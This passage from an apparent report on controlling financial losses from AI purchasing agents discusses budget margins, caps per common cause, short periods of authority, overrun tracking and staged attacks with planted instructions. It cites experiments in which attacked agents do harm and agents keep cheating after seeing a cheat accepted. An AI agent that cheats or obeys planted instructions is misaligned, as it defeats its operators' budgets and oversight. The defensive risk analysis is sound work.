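A company can include the bad case in its charges from the start. For the purchasing agent, this means adding $1,500 to the estimate. A general margin such as the 40% in the Basel formula would bring the estimate to $7,042, which is enough for the shortage in the table but not if the component doubled in price. An add-on does not depend on detecting anything, so it avoids the delay that made the higher charges ineffective in the simulation, but it leaves some of the budget unused. If the company had charged the full price of every purchase against the 50 agents' budget, losses would have stayed within tolerance however little the company recovered, because it cannot lose more on a purchase than it paid. But that amounts to a cap on face value, which lets the agents buy considerably less.

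A cap for each common cause is more selective. The company could extend its cap on the face value of refund offers to each group of commitments that could become expensive together, such as refunds on one product or contracts for one component. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest a gentler version, in which each action in a group uses more of the budget than the one before. Insurers use a blunter version. According to Trout and colleagues, they exclude large failures at AI model providers from coverage and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

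Such caps protect only against causes someone has thought of. A per-product limit doesn't protect the company if a faulty model offers excessive refunds on every product, so the company would also need a limit for all the agents running on one model.

Short periods of authority leave less time for things to go wrong. With Nagaraj and Lee's settings, an attacked agent has a 91% chance of doing harm in 12 steps and a 45% chance in three. The company's forecast of the agent's behaviour also has to hold only until the next review, which the company can schedule for each model update. Vaid's experiments offer some support for starting afresh. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% for agents whose first problem came with no earlier work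 to look at. Short periods of authority do not shorten contracts an agent has already signed, so they work only alongside limits on the length and cost of those contracts.

To find out whether these measures are enough, a company could record, for each commitment, the charge, the model that made the commitment, the final cost and the reason for any overrun. If the charges are true 95th percentiles, about five of every 100 closed commitments should cost more than their charge. If the commitments were unrelated, ten or more overruns in 100 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Overruns that all come in the same week or involve the same supplier can push the total over budget even if each charge is right on its own. The company should also set charges using data from one version of a model and check them against the next version's results, since a jump in overruns after an update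 would show that the old data no longer applied.

Real shocks are rare, so companies would also have to stage them. They could give a group of agents the same price alert or planted instruction in a test environment with realistic contracts, then measure the total loss and how long the monitoring took to react. The testers who attack the agents should know which controls are in place, because real attackers will try to find out.

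A single company will still see too few contracts to estimate rare disasters. If 100 companies with similar agents pooled 130 clean contracts each, they could put the failure rate below about 0.02%, provided that failures were independent. That would rule out both rates in the $50,000 example. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database like this, but insurers have often preferred to keep such data to themselves. The major cyber insurers did not form a partnership to share theirs until 2021.
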